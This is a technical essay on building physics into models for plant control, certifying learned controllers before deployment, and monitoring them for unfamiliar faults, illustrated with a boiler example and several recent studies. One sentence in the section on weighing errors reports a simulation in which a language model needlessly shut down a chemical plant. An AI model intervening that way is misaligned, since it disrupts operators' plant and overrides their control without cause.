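An adaptive controller can correct its commands only after an error appears, whereas a controller whose model already contains the right physics could give the right command at the first reading after a fault. Engineers can build physics into a model by penalising violations of a known equation during training, training a network to predict only the error of a physical model, fixing the form of the equations and learning their parts, or searching for a short explicit equation. Plant records alone don't determine how a model behaves outside the conditions covered by its training data, so the question for each approach is how much of that behaviour the added physics determines.

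### Penalising violations of an equation

The loosest approach is a physics-informed loss, which adds a penalty to the training score when the network's output violates a known equation. For a network that predicts the boiler's steam enthalpy ĥ from the fuel flow f and the water flow w, the loss might be

loss = mean of (ĥ − measured enthalpy)² + λ × mean of (ĥ − 1,086 − 45,000 × f/w)²

where λ sets the weight of the physics. The penalty needs no measurements, so engineers can compute it for any pair of flows, including dangerous ones that nobody would try on the plant. It's easy to waste this advantage. If they compute it only at the recorded ratio of 17, a network that outputs 3,733 for every input has zero loss, and it will still output 3,733 after the pump weakens. If they also compute it at 6 kg/s of fuel and 80 kg/s of water, the loss reaches zero only when the network outputs 4,461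 there.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a penalty helps outside the range of the training data in *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation*. The Grad-Shafranov equation describes the balance between pressure and magnetic force in a tokamak plasma. Their network takes four numbers describing the plasma's outline and predicts the magnetic flux on a grid of about 16,000 points. The penalty covers violations of the equation, errors in the total current, and any flux on the outline, where it should be zero.

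One study trained a network on 6,000 plasma shapes in three ways, then tested it on 2,000 shapes from the same parameter ranges and 2,000 from wider ones. For example, the plasma ring's radius ranged from 1.0 to 1.5 in training and from 0.5 to 2.0 in the wider set.

| Training in Ding and colleagues' study | Error, familiar ranges | Error, wider ranges | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver data only | 0.26% | 10.17% | 39.8-fold |
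| Physics penalty only | 0.68% | 10.37% | 15.2-fold |
| Penalty plus data at 100 points per shape | 0.48% | 4.76% | 9.9-fold |

(The paper prints 8.9 for the last growth factor, but its own errors work out to 9.9.)

The penalty alone did not help outside the training ranges. On familiar shapes, it reduced violations of the equation by nearly four orders of magnitude compared with training on data alone. But its error on the wider set was slightly larger than with data alone, and grew by a smaller factor only because it started higher. Combining the penalty with sparse data roughly halved the error. Ding and colleagues suggest that a few data points guide the training towards a better solution of the equation. But the spread of errors across shapes was still as large as the average error, so some shapes had errors of more than 9 per cent.

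Ding and colleagues applied the penalty only to shapes in the training ranges. Because the penalty needs no solver output, they could have applied it to the wider ranges too. That would probably have reduced the error a good deal, but the wider shapes would then have been inside the training ranges. For a plant, this drawback is usually worth accepting. Engineers who can write down the equation for a fault should train on it, then test on a fault they left out of training.

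### Enforcing the equation at the time of use

A network can also use an equation after its training has finished. Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, built a solver called NOVA that does this for equations of heat, fluid flow and chemical reactions. It works in three steps:

1. A search program tries 200 network designs and trains each one briefly on solved examples.
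2. It recomputes each network's last layer so that the output satisfies the known equation as closely as possible, and keeps the design with the smallest error on validation cases.
3. For a new case, an engineer supplies the equation, the starting state and the conditions at the edges, and the program recomputes the last layer again.

The last step is fast because the network's output is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, so the program can find the weights v by least squares. It minimises |Av − b|² + λ|v|², where A and b come from the new case's equation and conditions. If the equation is nonlinear, the program repeats the calculation a few times.

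The table compares NOVA with U-Nets, a common type of image network, trained only on data.

| Problem, and what changed in the new cases | NOVA, familiar cases | NOVA, new cases | U-Net, familiar cases | U-Net, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical patterns: starting state | 0.0029 | 0.0046 | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| Fluid flow: four inlet channels instead of one to three | 0.044 | 0.095 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
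| Heat: form of the heat source | 0.0030 | 0.0026 to 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.97 |

In six comparisons on new cases, NOVA's error was smaller by a factor of 5.4 to 173, with an average of about 99. The gain was smallest on fluid flow, probably the hardest of the three problems.

Most of this gain comes from the equation. When Wei and colleagues trained NOVA's chosen design for the chemical patterns on data alone, its error on new starting states was 0.31, even after a hundred times as much training. With the equation, the error was 0.0046. The choice of design mattered much less, since the design with the lowest training error still reached 0.0092 with the equation.

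For a plant, NOVA is a fast way to work out the consequences of a fault whose equation somebody already knows. If a pipe splits, somebody has to find out that it is leaking, and how much, before NOVA can help.

### Learning only the error of a physical model

A hybrid model keeps a physical equation and trains a network to predict what the equation gets wrong:

prediction = physical model + r(inputs)

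Outside the training support, the physical part still follows its equation, but the data no longer determine r.

Suppose again that 95 per cent of the fuel's heat reaches the water, not the 90 per cent in the boiler's formula. At the recorded ratio of 17, the formula gives 3,733 and the real steam is at 3,880, so the network learns a correction of +147. When the pump weakens to 80 kg/s with fuel at 6 kg/s, the true value is about 4,650. The formula alone gives 4,461. If the correction stays at 147, the hybrid gives 4,608, which is about 40 too low. A network with no formula could fit the same records by always outputting 3,880, which would be about 770 too low. However, the hybrid's correction might not stay at 147, because the records cover only the ratio of 17.

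Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, compared several kinds of model on real equipment, a miniature greenhouse with a heater and a fan. Their physical model is

dT/dt = H / (ρVC) − F × (T − T_room) / V

where T is the temperature inside, H the heater's power, F the airflow through the fan, V the volume of air, and ρ and C the density and specific heat of air. The hybrid adds a learned term to the right-hand side. They also trained a linear model and an LSTM, a neural network for time series.

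For the interpolation tests, the training data reached 36.9 °C and the test temperatures lay within the training range. For the extrapolation tests, the training data stopped at 29.7 °C and the test temperatures reached 30.3, 30.0 and 33.3 °C.

| Model in Rasheed and colleagues' study | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Least accurate | Still poor, with about the same error |
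| Linear | Moderate | Less accurate than before |
| LSTM | Most accurate | Less accurate than before |
| Hybrid | Close to the LSTM | Less accurate than before, but better than the LSTM in some tests |

The physical model did badly because its equation assumes that no heat escapes through the walls and that the heater warms the air instantly. With the fan off and the 100-watt heater at full power, the equation would warm the greenhouse's 0.15 cubic metres of air by about 33 °C a minute, without ever levelling off. The learned term therefore has to cancel most of the equation's prediction whenever the heater runs without the fan. Physics helps a hybrid like this much less than it helps the boiler hybrid, whose formula is off by a few per cent.

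The study is weak evidence about extrapolation to higher temperatures. Two of the three tests went only 0.6 and 0.3 °C past the training data, and the sensor's uncertainty was 0.5 °C. The errors of the LSTM and the hybrid rose sharply in the test that went 0.3 °C past, in which the heater stayed off for long periods, and were slightly lower in the test that went 3.6 °C past. The unfamiliar pattern of commands probably caused the rise, and a check on the temperature range alone would miss it.

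### Fixing the form and learning the parts

Engineers sometimes know how a quantity enters the equations without knowing the rest of them. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, studied systems whose rate of change has the form

dx/dt = θ × g(x) + h(x)

Here x is the state, θ is a physical parameter such as the strength of gravity, and the model learns the functions g and h. If both functions are correct throughout some region of states, the model is exactly right for any new θ as long as the system stays in that region, because changing θ changes neither function.

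The boiler fits this form if θ is the heat in a kilogram of gas and x is the steam's enthalpy (h is now a function). Suppose the steam responds with a time constant of one minute. Then

g = 0.9 × (fuel / water) / 60 and h(x) = (1,086 − x) / 60

With 6 kg/s of fuel, 102 kg/s of water and θ at 50,000, the term θg adds 44.1 kJ/kg per second. When the steam is at 3,733 kJ/kg, h removes the same amount, so the steam is steady. If richer gas raises θ to 55,000, θg rises to 48.5. The steam at first heats up by 4.4 kJ/kg per second, passes 3,900 after about a minute and settles at 3,998. A model with the right g and h predicts this even if it was trained only on gas at 50,000.

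But training data at a single θ don't show which part of the heating belongs to g and which to h. A model that assigns half of the burner's heat to h fits the old data perfectly, but it predicts that the richer gas will bring the steam to only 3,865, which is within the limit. To find the right split, engineers need either data at two values of θ or advance knowledge of which term θ multiplies. Wang and colleagues supplied that knowledge. The functions also have to be right in every state the boiler passes through, including the final one, where the steam reaches 3,998, hotter than anything in the records.

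#### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on three simulators, two of charged particles in electromagnetic fields and one of shallow water. They trained the water model with gravity at 1.0 and tested it at 1.5. An error of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. The model's error was 0.00000000007, the same as at the gravity it was trained on. A similar model that had to learn how gravity affects the water had an error of 1.06.

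They also reversed the charge of the particles, which should make the particles circle in the opposite direction. In one of the simulators, the structured model reversed the direction correctly in all ten training runs, while the model without the supplied form did so in only one. All the training particles had circled the same way, so that model had learned a surface correlation and kept the particles circling in the old direction.

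With the other particle simulator, the model's error in particle speed after the reversal rose from 4.6 per cent at 25 steps to 36 per cent at 200, because the particles had moved into states that the training data didn't cover.

The fixed form also limited the build-up of small errors. In the first particle simulator, Wang and colleagues ran each model for 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training run. The structured model's energy stayed bounded in all five training runs, and the unstructured model's in none. That stability would be useful in a simulator for training controllers. However, these simulated systems were small and the researchers knew their correct form, which nobody knows for certain for a damaged plant.

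#### Which faults fall outside the form

| Change to the boiler | Effect on the equation | Does θg + h still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Richer gas | θ rises to 55,000 | Yes |
| Water meter reads 10 per cent high | The same as raising θ to 55,000 | Yes, with the new θ |
| Weak pump | The flow ratio takes a new value | Yes, if g is right at that ratio |
| Broken feedwater heater | The 1,086 in h falls | Only if the feedwater's enthalpy is an input |
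| Split pipe after the meter | Water in g becomes water minus the leak | No |

During a fault, the controller has to estimate the new θ. The fixed form makes this easy, because θ = (dx/dt − h) / g. If the steam heats up by 4.4 kJ/kg per second, θ must be 55,000. A controller that adjusts only this number needs far less data than one that adjusts thousands of weights.

A leak can distort this estimate. Suppose 5 kg/s escapes from the split pipe. At 6 kg/s of fuel and a metered 102 kg/s of water, the steam settles at about 3,870, exactly as if θ had risen to about 52,600. With that value of θ, the model predicts 3,870 at every load with the same metered ratio of water to fuel. But at 4 kg/s of fuel and a metered 68 kg/s of water, the same leak takes a larger share of the flow and the steam reaches 3,943, so the model misses the danger at this lower load.

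Wang and colleagues found much larger failures when they changed a quantity whose role they had not supplied to the model. Changing an exponent in the water model's pressure law raised the error about a billionfold. Changing the width of the particles raised it 111-fold in one simulator and 7-fold in the other. In each case, a comparison model that had the missing information succeeded. The paper calls these failures "refusals", a term that could mislead an operator because the model still outputs a forecast.

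Some structures also make it impossible for a model to represent certain faults. In these models, the friction rate is the square of a learned number, so friction can never add energy. When the true rate was −0.5, so that the system gained energy, the closest rate the model could learn was zero. A boiler model that only lets a pipe lose heat would have the same problem if a fuel leak started a fire beside the pipe.

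### Searching for an explicit equation

The tightest constraint is to require that the whole model be a short formula. In an early neural version of this idea, Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, built a network from units that multiply two numbers, take a sine or cosine, apply a smooth threshold, or pass a number on unchanged. Its loss is

loss = mean squared error + λ × sum of |weights|

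The penalty drives unneeded weights to zero, and an engineer can read what remains as a formula. Outside the range of the training data, the model keeps applying that formula, whether or not it is still correct.

This works very well when the formula is right. Martius and Lampert trained the network on a pendulum with angles and speeds between −2 and 2, then tested it on values as far out as −4 and 4. The network had learned the sine in the pendulum's equation, and its error was 0.016, compared with 0.364 for an ordinary network.

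A wrong formula can fit the training data as well as the correct one. In one of their artificial problems, nine of ten runs found an incorrect formula. Its error within the training range was 0.01, the same as the correct formula's, but far outside that range its error was 0.35, compared with 0.011 for the correct formula. The search found the correct formula reliably only after they removed the cosine unit, a change that would be hard to choose without knowing the answer.

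If the units can't express the true equation, the advantage mostly disappears. The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart include a division, which the network lacked. Just outside the training range, its error was 0.062, against 0.018 for the ordinary network. Farther out, the two were about equal, at 0.180 and 0.195. The boiler's energy balance also contains a division, so this network couldn't represent it exactly, though it could represent the safety margin, water − 16 × fuel.

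Even then, preferring short formulas would lead to a wrong one on the boiler's records. "Margin = fuel" and "margin = water/17" each fit every record with a single term, but both would miss the weak pump. The true formula needs two terms.

Other methods choose from a list of candidate terms. Wang and colleagues tried one on noise-free data from a particle simulator, with the correct terms on the list. Its worst coefficient was off by only 0.07 per cent, and it was more accurate than their own structured model. But with 5 per cent noise, the error reached 0.94. A version that doesn't calculate rates of change from noisy readings kept it to 0.10. Such a search may be the best choice for a plant with a few well-understood variables. It suits a large plant less well, because nobody can be sure the list is complete.

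### When a fault breaks the built-in equation

Most built-in equations combine a physical law with assumptions about the equipment, for example that all the metered water reaches the boiler. A fault can make these assumptions false even though the law still holds. Before testing a physics-based model, engineers should list the assumptions behind each equation and include at least one fault that violates each assumption. For the boiler's balance equation, they would include a leak, a drifting meter, and soot on the tubes, which lowers the share of heat that reaches the water.

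A physics-based model can do worse than a flexible one when one of its assumptions fails. Suppose a network receives the measured steam temperature along with the two flows. If its training weighted the balance heavily, its estimate may stay near the temperature implied by the flow meters even when the thermometer is right. Keeping the equation separate from the network avoids this, and the gap between the calculated and measured temperatures then serves as an alarm.

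Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Physics-Transfer Learning*, note that the mechanisms of many real systems cannot be written compactly as explicit equations. For systems with no usable equation to build in, they train a model on simple simulations and check it on increasingly realistic ones before applying it to the target system. They also propose numerical indicators of whether the transfer is likely to work, and report that these identified incorrect physical assumptions before the predictions failed. Their tests covered quantum energies and the sliding of materials, so it is an open question whether similar indicators would catch a broken assumption in a running plant.

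### Whether better predictions have improved control

The comparisons by Ding, Wei, Wang, and Martius and Lampert evaluated predictions, and none tested a controller under a fault it was not trained on. Some of the reported gains may also come from simulated training data that resemble the test data, as with other physics-informed models.

The best evidence here that better predictions lead to better decisions comes from a design task, in which Wei and colleagues used NOVA to guide a program that designs small fluid-carrying chips. Over ten designs, NOVA's guidance lowered the pressure drop by about 15 per cent on average compared with no guidance, while guidance from the data-trained U-Net made no significant difference. However, a designer can check each chip in a simulator before anybody builds it, whereas a controller has to act without stopping for such a check.

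Rasheed and colleagues ran controllers on their real greenhouse, without faults. A model-predictive controller using the plain linear model had the smallest tracking error, although the hybrid and the LSTM made better forecasts. The differences were too small, given the sensor's uncertainty, to establish which controller was best. Frequent feedback can make up for a mediocre model when the plant is slow and has no faults. Better forecasts also did not guarantee better control in the tokamak experiments by Shi and colleagues.

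There is still good reason to expect some benefit, as the boiler with the 95 per cent heat share shows. Suppose the pump weakens to 80 kg/s, and a controller then chooses the fuel flow that its model predicts will bring the steam to 3,900. With the 90 per cent formula alone, it chooses 5.0 kg/s, and the real steam settles at about 4,055. With the hybrid's correction of 147, it chooses 4.74 kg/s, and the steam settles almost exactly at 3,900. The hybrid's forecast at the moment of the fault was about 40 too low, but the new command brings the flow ratio back to 16.9, close to the ratios in the records, where the correction is accurate. Control depends most on the model's accuracy in the states that the controller's commands lead to, which an average forecast error doesn't measure.

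A direct test would keep the control algorithm fixed and change only the model inside it. Engineers would run the controller in a closed loop with each model in turn (the physical formula, a plain network and the hybrid), apply the same unfamiliar faults, and compare the peak enthalpy. Some of the faults should make the built-in equation wrong. For example, if the pipe splits and 22 kg/s leaks out after the meter, the hybrid still predicts an enthalpy of 3,880 at 6 kg/s of fuel. The controller would then raise the fuel slightly, to 6.04 kg/s, while the steam's actual enthalpy rose toward about 4,670.

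## Deciding whether to deploy and when to hand control back

After testing, engineers may have a controller that handles every fault they thought of, but no proof that it handles others. They can deploy it, reject it or abstain. Abstaining means running the plant on a fallback controller, a simpler one they already trust, until the evidence improves. This usually reduces output, whereas deploying an unsafe controller can damage the plant. After deployment, a monitor can still switch to the fallback while the plant is running, so engineers also need to decide when it should switch.

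### From stress tests to a decision

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, developed a statistical procedure for deciding whether to deploy a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They tried it on a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman plant. The procedure starts from a "deployment contract", which lists the mix of conditions the policy must handle, the highest permitted failure rate ε, an error level α and the fallback controller. Their contract used 70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressful scenarios, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.10.

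A simulated run fails if its score is below 0.8, where

score = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time / run length)

A policy is unsafe if it fails in more than 5 per cent of the contract's scenarios. Both definitions are lenient. A violation rate of 10 per cent lowers the score by only 0.05, so a run can break a limit and still pass. A policy that fails 4 per cent of its runs counts as safe, although with the paper machine's eight-hour runs that would mean one failed run about every eight days.

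The procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers list the conditions that could make control harder and give each a range. For the paper machine, these were sensor noise, delay and drift. Each combination of values is a point in the "stress space".
2. A program searches this space for the boundary between passing and failing. From 50 initial runs, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested point a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. It then simulates the point with the highest value of −|μ − 0.8| + 2σ + γw, updates the model and repeats. The first term favours points near the boundary and the second favours poorly known ones. The weight w is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, and γ rises during the search.
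3. A small neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns a summary of the search into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.
4. A separate set of 500 calibration policies determines a margin q, which allows for the network's errors.
5. If p̂ + q is at most 0.05, the decision is to deploy. If p̂ alone exceeds 0.05, it is to reject. Otherwise it is to abstain.

The weight w shortens the search, which took 152 simulated runs on average, compared with 185 for Straddle, an older method without the weight, and 280 to 320 for two others. But the weight also gives rare faults the lowest priority. After scaling, the third term can add up to 10 to a point's value, while the first can subtract at most 1. The program may therefore keep simulating common conditions far from the boundary before it tries rare ones close to it.

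### Working out the margin

To calibrate the procedure, testers run each of the 500 policies in fresh scenarios from the contract and record whether it is really unsafe (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). Each policy then gets an error score:

s = max(0, y − p̂)

A safe policy always scores 0, and an unsafe one scores 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the risk the network predicted. The score is therefore high when the network underestimated the danger. For example, an unsafe policy scores 0.03 if its predicted risk was 0.97 and 0.80 if it was 0.20.

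The margin q is the kth smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 500 policies and α = 0.10, this is 0.9 × 501 = 450.9, so q is the 451st smallest score. If a new policy comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its score exceeds q is therefore at most 50 in 501, just under 10 per cent. An unsafe policy can pass the deployment test only if its score exceeds q, because a p̂ of 0.05 or less means a score of at least 0.95.

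The procedure cannot deploy any policy if the margin q exceeds 0.05, since p̂ is never negative. The margin exceeds 0.05 once 50 of the 500 calibration policies are unsafe and have predicted risks below 0.95. If 60 of them are unsafe and each fails in 20 per cent of scenarios, a network that predicted failure rates perfectly would output 0.20 for all 60. The margin would then be 0.80, and the procedure would reject even a policy that never fails. With a pool like this, the network has to act as a classifier that outputs nearly 1 for most unsafe policies, rather than estimate their failure rates.

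The margin can also be too small to have any effect. If fewer than 50 policies have a score above 0, q is zero and the procedure never abstains. All three decisions are possible only when q is greater than 0 and at most 0.05. Anyone judging such a certificate should ask for the value of q and the number of unsafe policies in the calibration set.

### What the guarantee and the results measure

The theorem in *DEPLOY-RL* limits the chance that a policy is both deployed and unsafe to 10 per cent, but a much larger share of the deployed policies could be unsafe. For example, if 1,000 policies go through the procedure and it deploys 100, then 90 of those 100 could be unsafe without violating the theorem, because they make up only 9 per cent of the original 1,000.

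Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the joint measure the marginal deployment risk, and the average risk per deployed case the selective deployment risk. They recommend the marginal measure for someone with a fixed limit on total risk, and the selective one for someone who wants to deploy only low-risk cases. A plant manager whose controller has just passed needs the selective one. Dividing the bound on marginal risk by the share of policies deployed gives a rough bound on selective risk. With a marginal bound of 10 per cent, if the procedure deploys half of all policies, up to about 20 per cent of those deployed could be unsafe.

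The results that Jang and colleagues report are of the selective kind:

| Conditions in the tests by Jang and colleagues | Deployed policies that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| As agreed in the contract | 4.4% |
| As agreed, best baseline in the main comparison | 8.6% |
| 10 per cent different from the contract | 7.2% |
| 30 per cent different | 19.4% |
| 30 per cent different, after recalibration | 9.2% |
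| Transfer to a different domain | 12–15% |

The 4.4 per cent is a measured result, and the theorem does not guarantee it for another plant. The advantage over other methods is also smaller than it appears from the first two rows, because the main comparison leaves out Straddle. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods to reach a definite decision on 85 per cent of policies, 4.8 per cent of the policies their procedure deployed were unsafe, compared with 7.2 per cent for Straddle, a reduction of a third rather than a half. The headline "coverage" of 88.6 per cent includes rejections as well as deployments.

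Abstaining did more for safety than any other part of the procedure. Without it, the unsafe share rose from 4.4 to 16.4 per cent. But when the procedure abstains, safety depends on the fallback controller, and conventional controllers did poorly in the same comparison. The unsafe share was 22.3 per cent for PID, 18.7 per cent for model-predictive control and 11.2 per cent for a robust version designed to tolerate bounded errors. Jang and colleagues used the robust version, with its limits tightened by 15 per cent, as their fallback. The 4.4 per cent figure covers only deployed policies, so it excludes failures under the fallback.

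### Why a new anomaly lies outside the guarantee

The theorem requires the new policy and the calibration policies to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Training 50 policies and submitting the best one breaks this condition. The theorem also defines "unsafe" by the scenarios in the contract, so it doesn't cover faults that the contract omits.

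Suppose the boiler's contract covers high demand and pump losses of up to 30 per cent. A policy that keeps the metered water flow at 17 times the fuel flow, cutting the fuel when the pump is weak, passes every scenario. Its predicted risk is close to zero, which is correct for the contract. If the pipe then splits after the meter and 22 kg/s leaks out, the steam's enthalpy rises towards 4,461 kJ/kg. Because the network made no error, a margin for its errors doesn't protect against this fault.

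Adding leaks to the contract may not help either. If 3 per cent of the scenarios contain a leak, a policy that fails only in those scenarios, but in all of them, has a failure rate of 3 per cent and counts as safe. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate contract for each group of faults, with its own permitted failure rate. They can also leave one group out, certify the policies on the rest, and count how many of the deployed policies fail on the omitted group. That would measure the effect of an unforeseen fault more directly than the 19.4 per cent figure, since conditions can differ from a contract by 30 per cent without containing any new mechanism.

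Jang and colleagues say their guarantees are relative to the simulator, and they recommend recalibrating and running the learned controller in "shadow mode" before deployment. In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live readings while another controller runs the plant. This can reveal odd commands, but not how they would affect the plant. Recalibrating for a new fault requires examples of policies failing under that fault. Engineers can collect these in a simulator, but it would be unsafe to collect them in a real boiler.

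### Recognising unfamiliar readings

Because certification can't cover every fault, a deployed controller also needs a monitor. A common design measures how far the current readings lie from the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance d:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ (no longer a predicted score) is their average in the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. Suppose the boiler's fuel flow averages 6 kg/s with a standard deviation of 1, the water flow averages 102 with a standard deviation of 17, and their correlation ρ is 0.98. If u and v are the numbers of standard deviations by which the fuel and water differ from their averages, the formula becomes

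d² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

When the pump weakens to 80 kg/s, u is 0 and v is −1.29, so d² is 1.67 / 0.0396 = 42.3 and d is 6.5. The water flow is only 1.29 standard deviations from its average, but the combination of the two flows is very unusual. If familiar readings follow a normal distribution, 1 per cent of them have a distance above 3.03, so 3.03 could serve as the alarm threshold.

| Situation | Fuel and metered water (kg/s) | Distance | Alarm | Actual state |
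|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pump | 6 and 80 | 6.50 | Yes | Overheating |
| Extra water | 6 and 120 | 5.32 | Yes | Safe |
| High demand | 9 and 153 | 3.02 | No | Safe |
| Split pipe | 6 and 102 | 0 | No | Overheating |

The monitor correctly classifies the weak pump and, narrowly, high demand. It raises a false alarm for extra water and misses the split pipe, whose flow readings are exactly average. Lowering the threshold wouldn't catch the split pipe, and raising it enough to ignore much larger amounts of extra water would make the monitor miss the weak pump. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that distance methods measure whether a model's features are atypical, not whether the input comes from a different distribution, so some of their errors are irreducible. Even a healthy boiler would exceed the current threshold about 14 times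 a day if the monitor checked it every minute.

#### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used this distance to choose between two controllers for a simulated particle beam. The learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets quickly, but only for arrangements like those in its training. The alternative, bounded extremum seeking, needs no model of the accelerator. It makes limited adjustments to the magnets and uses a measured score of beam quality to find better settings. It handles change but can be slow with this many magnets, and may stop at mediocre settings.

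A profile of the beam contains 16,000 numbers, too many for a reliable covariance matrix. Saxena and Scheinker therefore trained a network on 680,000 familiar profiles to compress each one to three numbers. They modelled the compressed profiles as a standard normal distribution, in which the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the origin. For example, a profile that compresses to (1, 2, 2) has a distance of 3. Extremum seeking takes over when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold.

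To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved one magnet by up to a metre. The beam became jagged and, in the worst cases, grew wide enough to hit the pipe. The distance rose from roughly 2–4 for most familiar profiles to about 5–6 when the magnet had moved far. The monitor never received the magnet's position, so the beam alone was enough to reveal the change.

This evidence is promising but early. It covers one kind of fault in one simulator, and Saxena and Scheinker leave a full closed-loop test of the combined controller to future work. The distances also fit the assumed distribution poorly. In a three-dimensional standard normal distribution, 90 per cent of points lie within 2.5 of the origin. If the plotted values are squared distances, 5 or 6 would be ordinary. Either way, the threshold should be based on distances measured on separate familiar profiles rather than on the theoretical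 distribution.

#### Checking the effect of each command

Some faults change how the plant responds while each sensor reading still looks normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine anomalies in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors recognised corrupted readings well, but delayed readings and changes in the effect of commands were much harder to detect.

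For such faults, a monitor can predict the next reading from the current reading and the command, and raise an alarm when the prediction is wrong. When flows are constant, the steam in a healthy boiler stays at the same temperature. After the pipe splits, if the steam responds with a time constant of one minute, its enthalpy starts to rise by 12 kJ/kg per second. A monitor that receives the steam temperature could detect the unexplained rise within seconds, before the temperature is unusual.

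The same team, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, later tested 15 detectors in six simulated environments (*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The best detector, which used both a forward and a backward prediction, had an average AUC of 0.958. A detector using only the forward prediction did about as well, and they recommend that simpler version. When its threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of anomalous moments, the best detector also flagged 12.8 per cent of healthy ones, so an operator couldn't hand over control at every alarm.

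The study also found a flaw in how researchers often test these monitors. Prediction errors can grow over a run even when nothing is wrong, so testers who compare scores from before and after a fault may mistake this drift for detection. Tested this way, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect faults in healthy runs. Comparing each moment with the same moment in a matching healthy run corrects for the drift. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, this correction cut one detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

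### Monitoring the safety margin instead

An unfamiliar state can be harmless, so a monitor that predicts danger can work better than one that measures novelty. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. Changing the pole's mass produced movements very unlike those in training, but the controller usually kept the pole upright. Stronger gravity, however, made it fail more often.

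Their monitor forecasts the system's next few states and calculates how close they come to a safety limit. On the boiler, this predicted margin would be 3,900 minus the highest forecast enthalpy, so a forecast peak of 3,850 gives a margin of 50. The monitor raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than C, an allowance for forecasting errors. If 90 per cent of past forecasts overestimated the margin by less than 30, C is 30 and no alarm goes off. If the forecasts get worse and C rises to 60, the same forecast triggers an alarm.

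The allowance adapts through a method called adaptive conformal prediction. C is the value that a share 1 − δₜ of past errors stay below, and δₜ changes after each forecast:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the allowance (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to raise C, and each success raises δₜ by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the long-run miss rate approaches 10 per cent however the data change. Lin and colleagues also retrain the forecasting model on cases it predicted badly, because a large allowance alone causes many false alarms.

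The monitor was tested on two simulated cars. One had lost 5 of its 21 laser range readings, and the other shared a track with five cars after training with only one.

| Unfamiliar condition and method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning (steps, maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing range readings: forecast alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| … with adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
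| … with allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Five other cars: forecast alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| … with adaptive allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| … with allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

When range readings were missing, most of the improvement came from retraining, which requires earlier experience of the same condition. The last row for each car is therefore evidence that the system learns quickly from a new condition, not that it is ready for the condition the first time it appears. Lin and colleagues also excluded runs shorter than 25 steps, so the results leave out the fastest crashes.

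The guarantee also applies only to a long-run average. With these settings, the miss rate over n forecasts can be as high as 10 per cent plus 21/n. A weak pump takes 16 seconds to overheat the boiler's steam, and at one forecast a second, every forecast in that time could miss without violating the guarantee. The bound falls to 20 per cent after 210 forecasts.

The method also assumes that the monitor has access to the true state of the system. In the car simulation, the missing readings affected only the controller, and the monitor still received the car's exact position. A boiler's monitor would depend on the same drifting meters as the controller.

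### Weighing the two errors

A monitor can leave the learned controller in charge of a dangerous state that looks familiar, or hand over control in a new but harmless one. The better threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the learned controller will break a limit if it stays in charge, and r the probability that the fallback will break it after a handover. If a violation costs H and a handover costs c, handing over is worthwhile when

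(p − r) × H > c

If a violation is 1,000 times as bad as a handover and the fallback never fails, the monitor should hand over once p, the probability of a violation if the learned controller stays in control, exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the fallback fails 1 per cent of the time, p has to exceed 1.1 per cent. A monitor tuned without accounting for the fallback's failure rate can therefore make the plant less safe. Unnecessary interventions also carry risks. In one simulation, a language model shut down a chemical plant by intervening needlessly.

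In tests on a simulated aircraft, a well-calibrated monitor avoided most needless handovers. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trained a network to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images taken on clear mornings. Rain or snow could make the estimates bad enough for the aircraft to leave the runway. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needs no camera. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs with changing weather, then used it on 900 more. With a 10 per cent risk tolerance, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of those that stopped would otherwise have failed.

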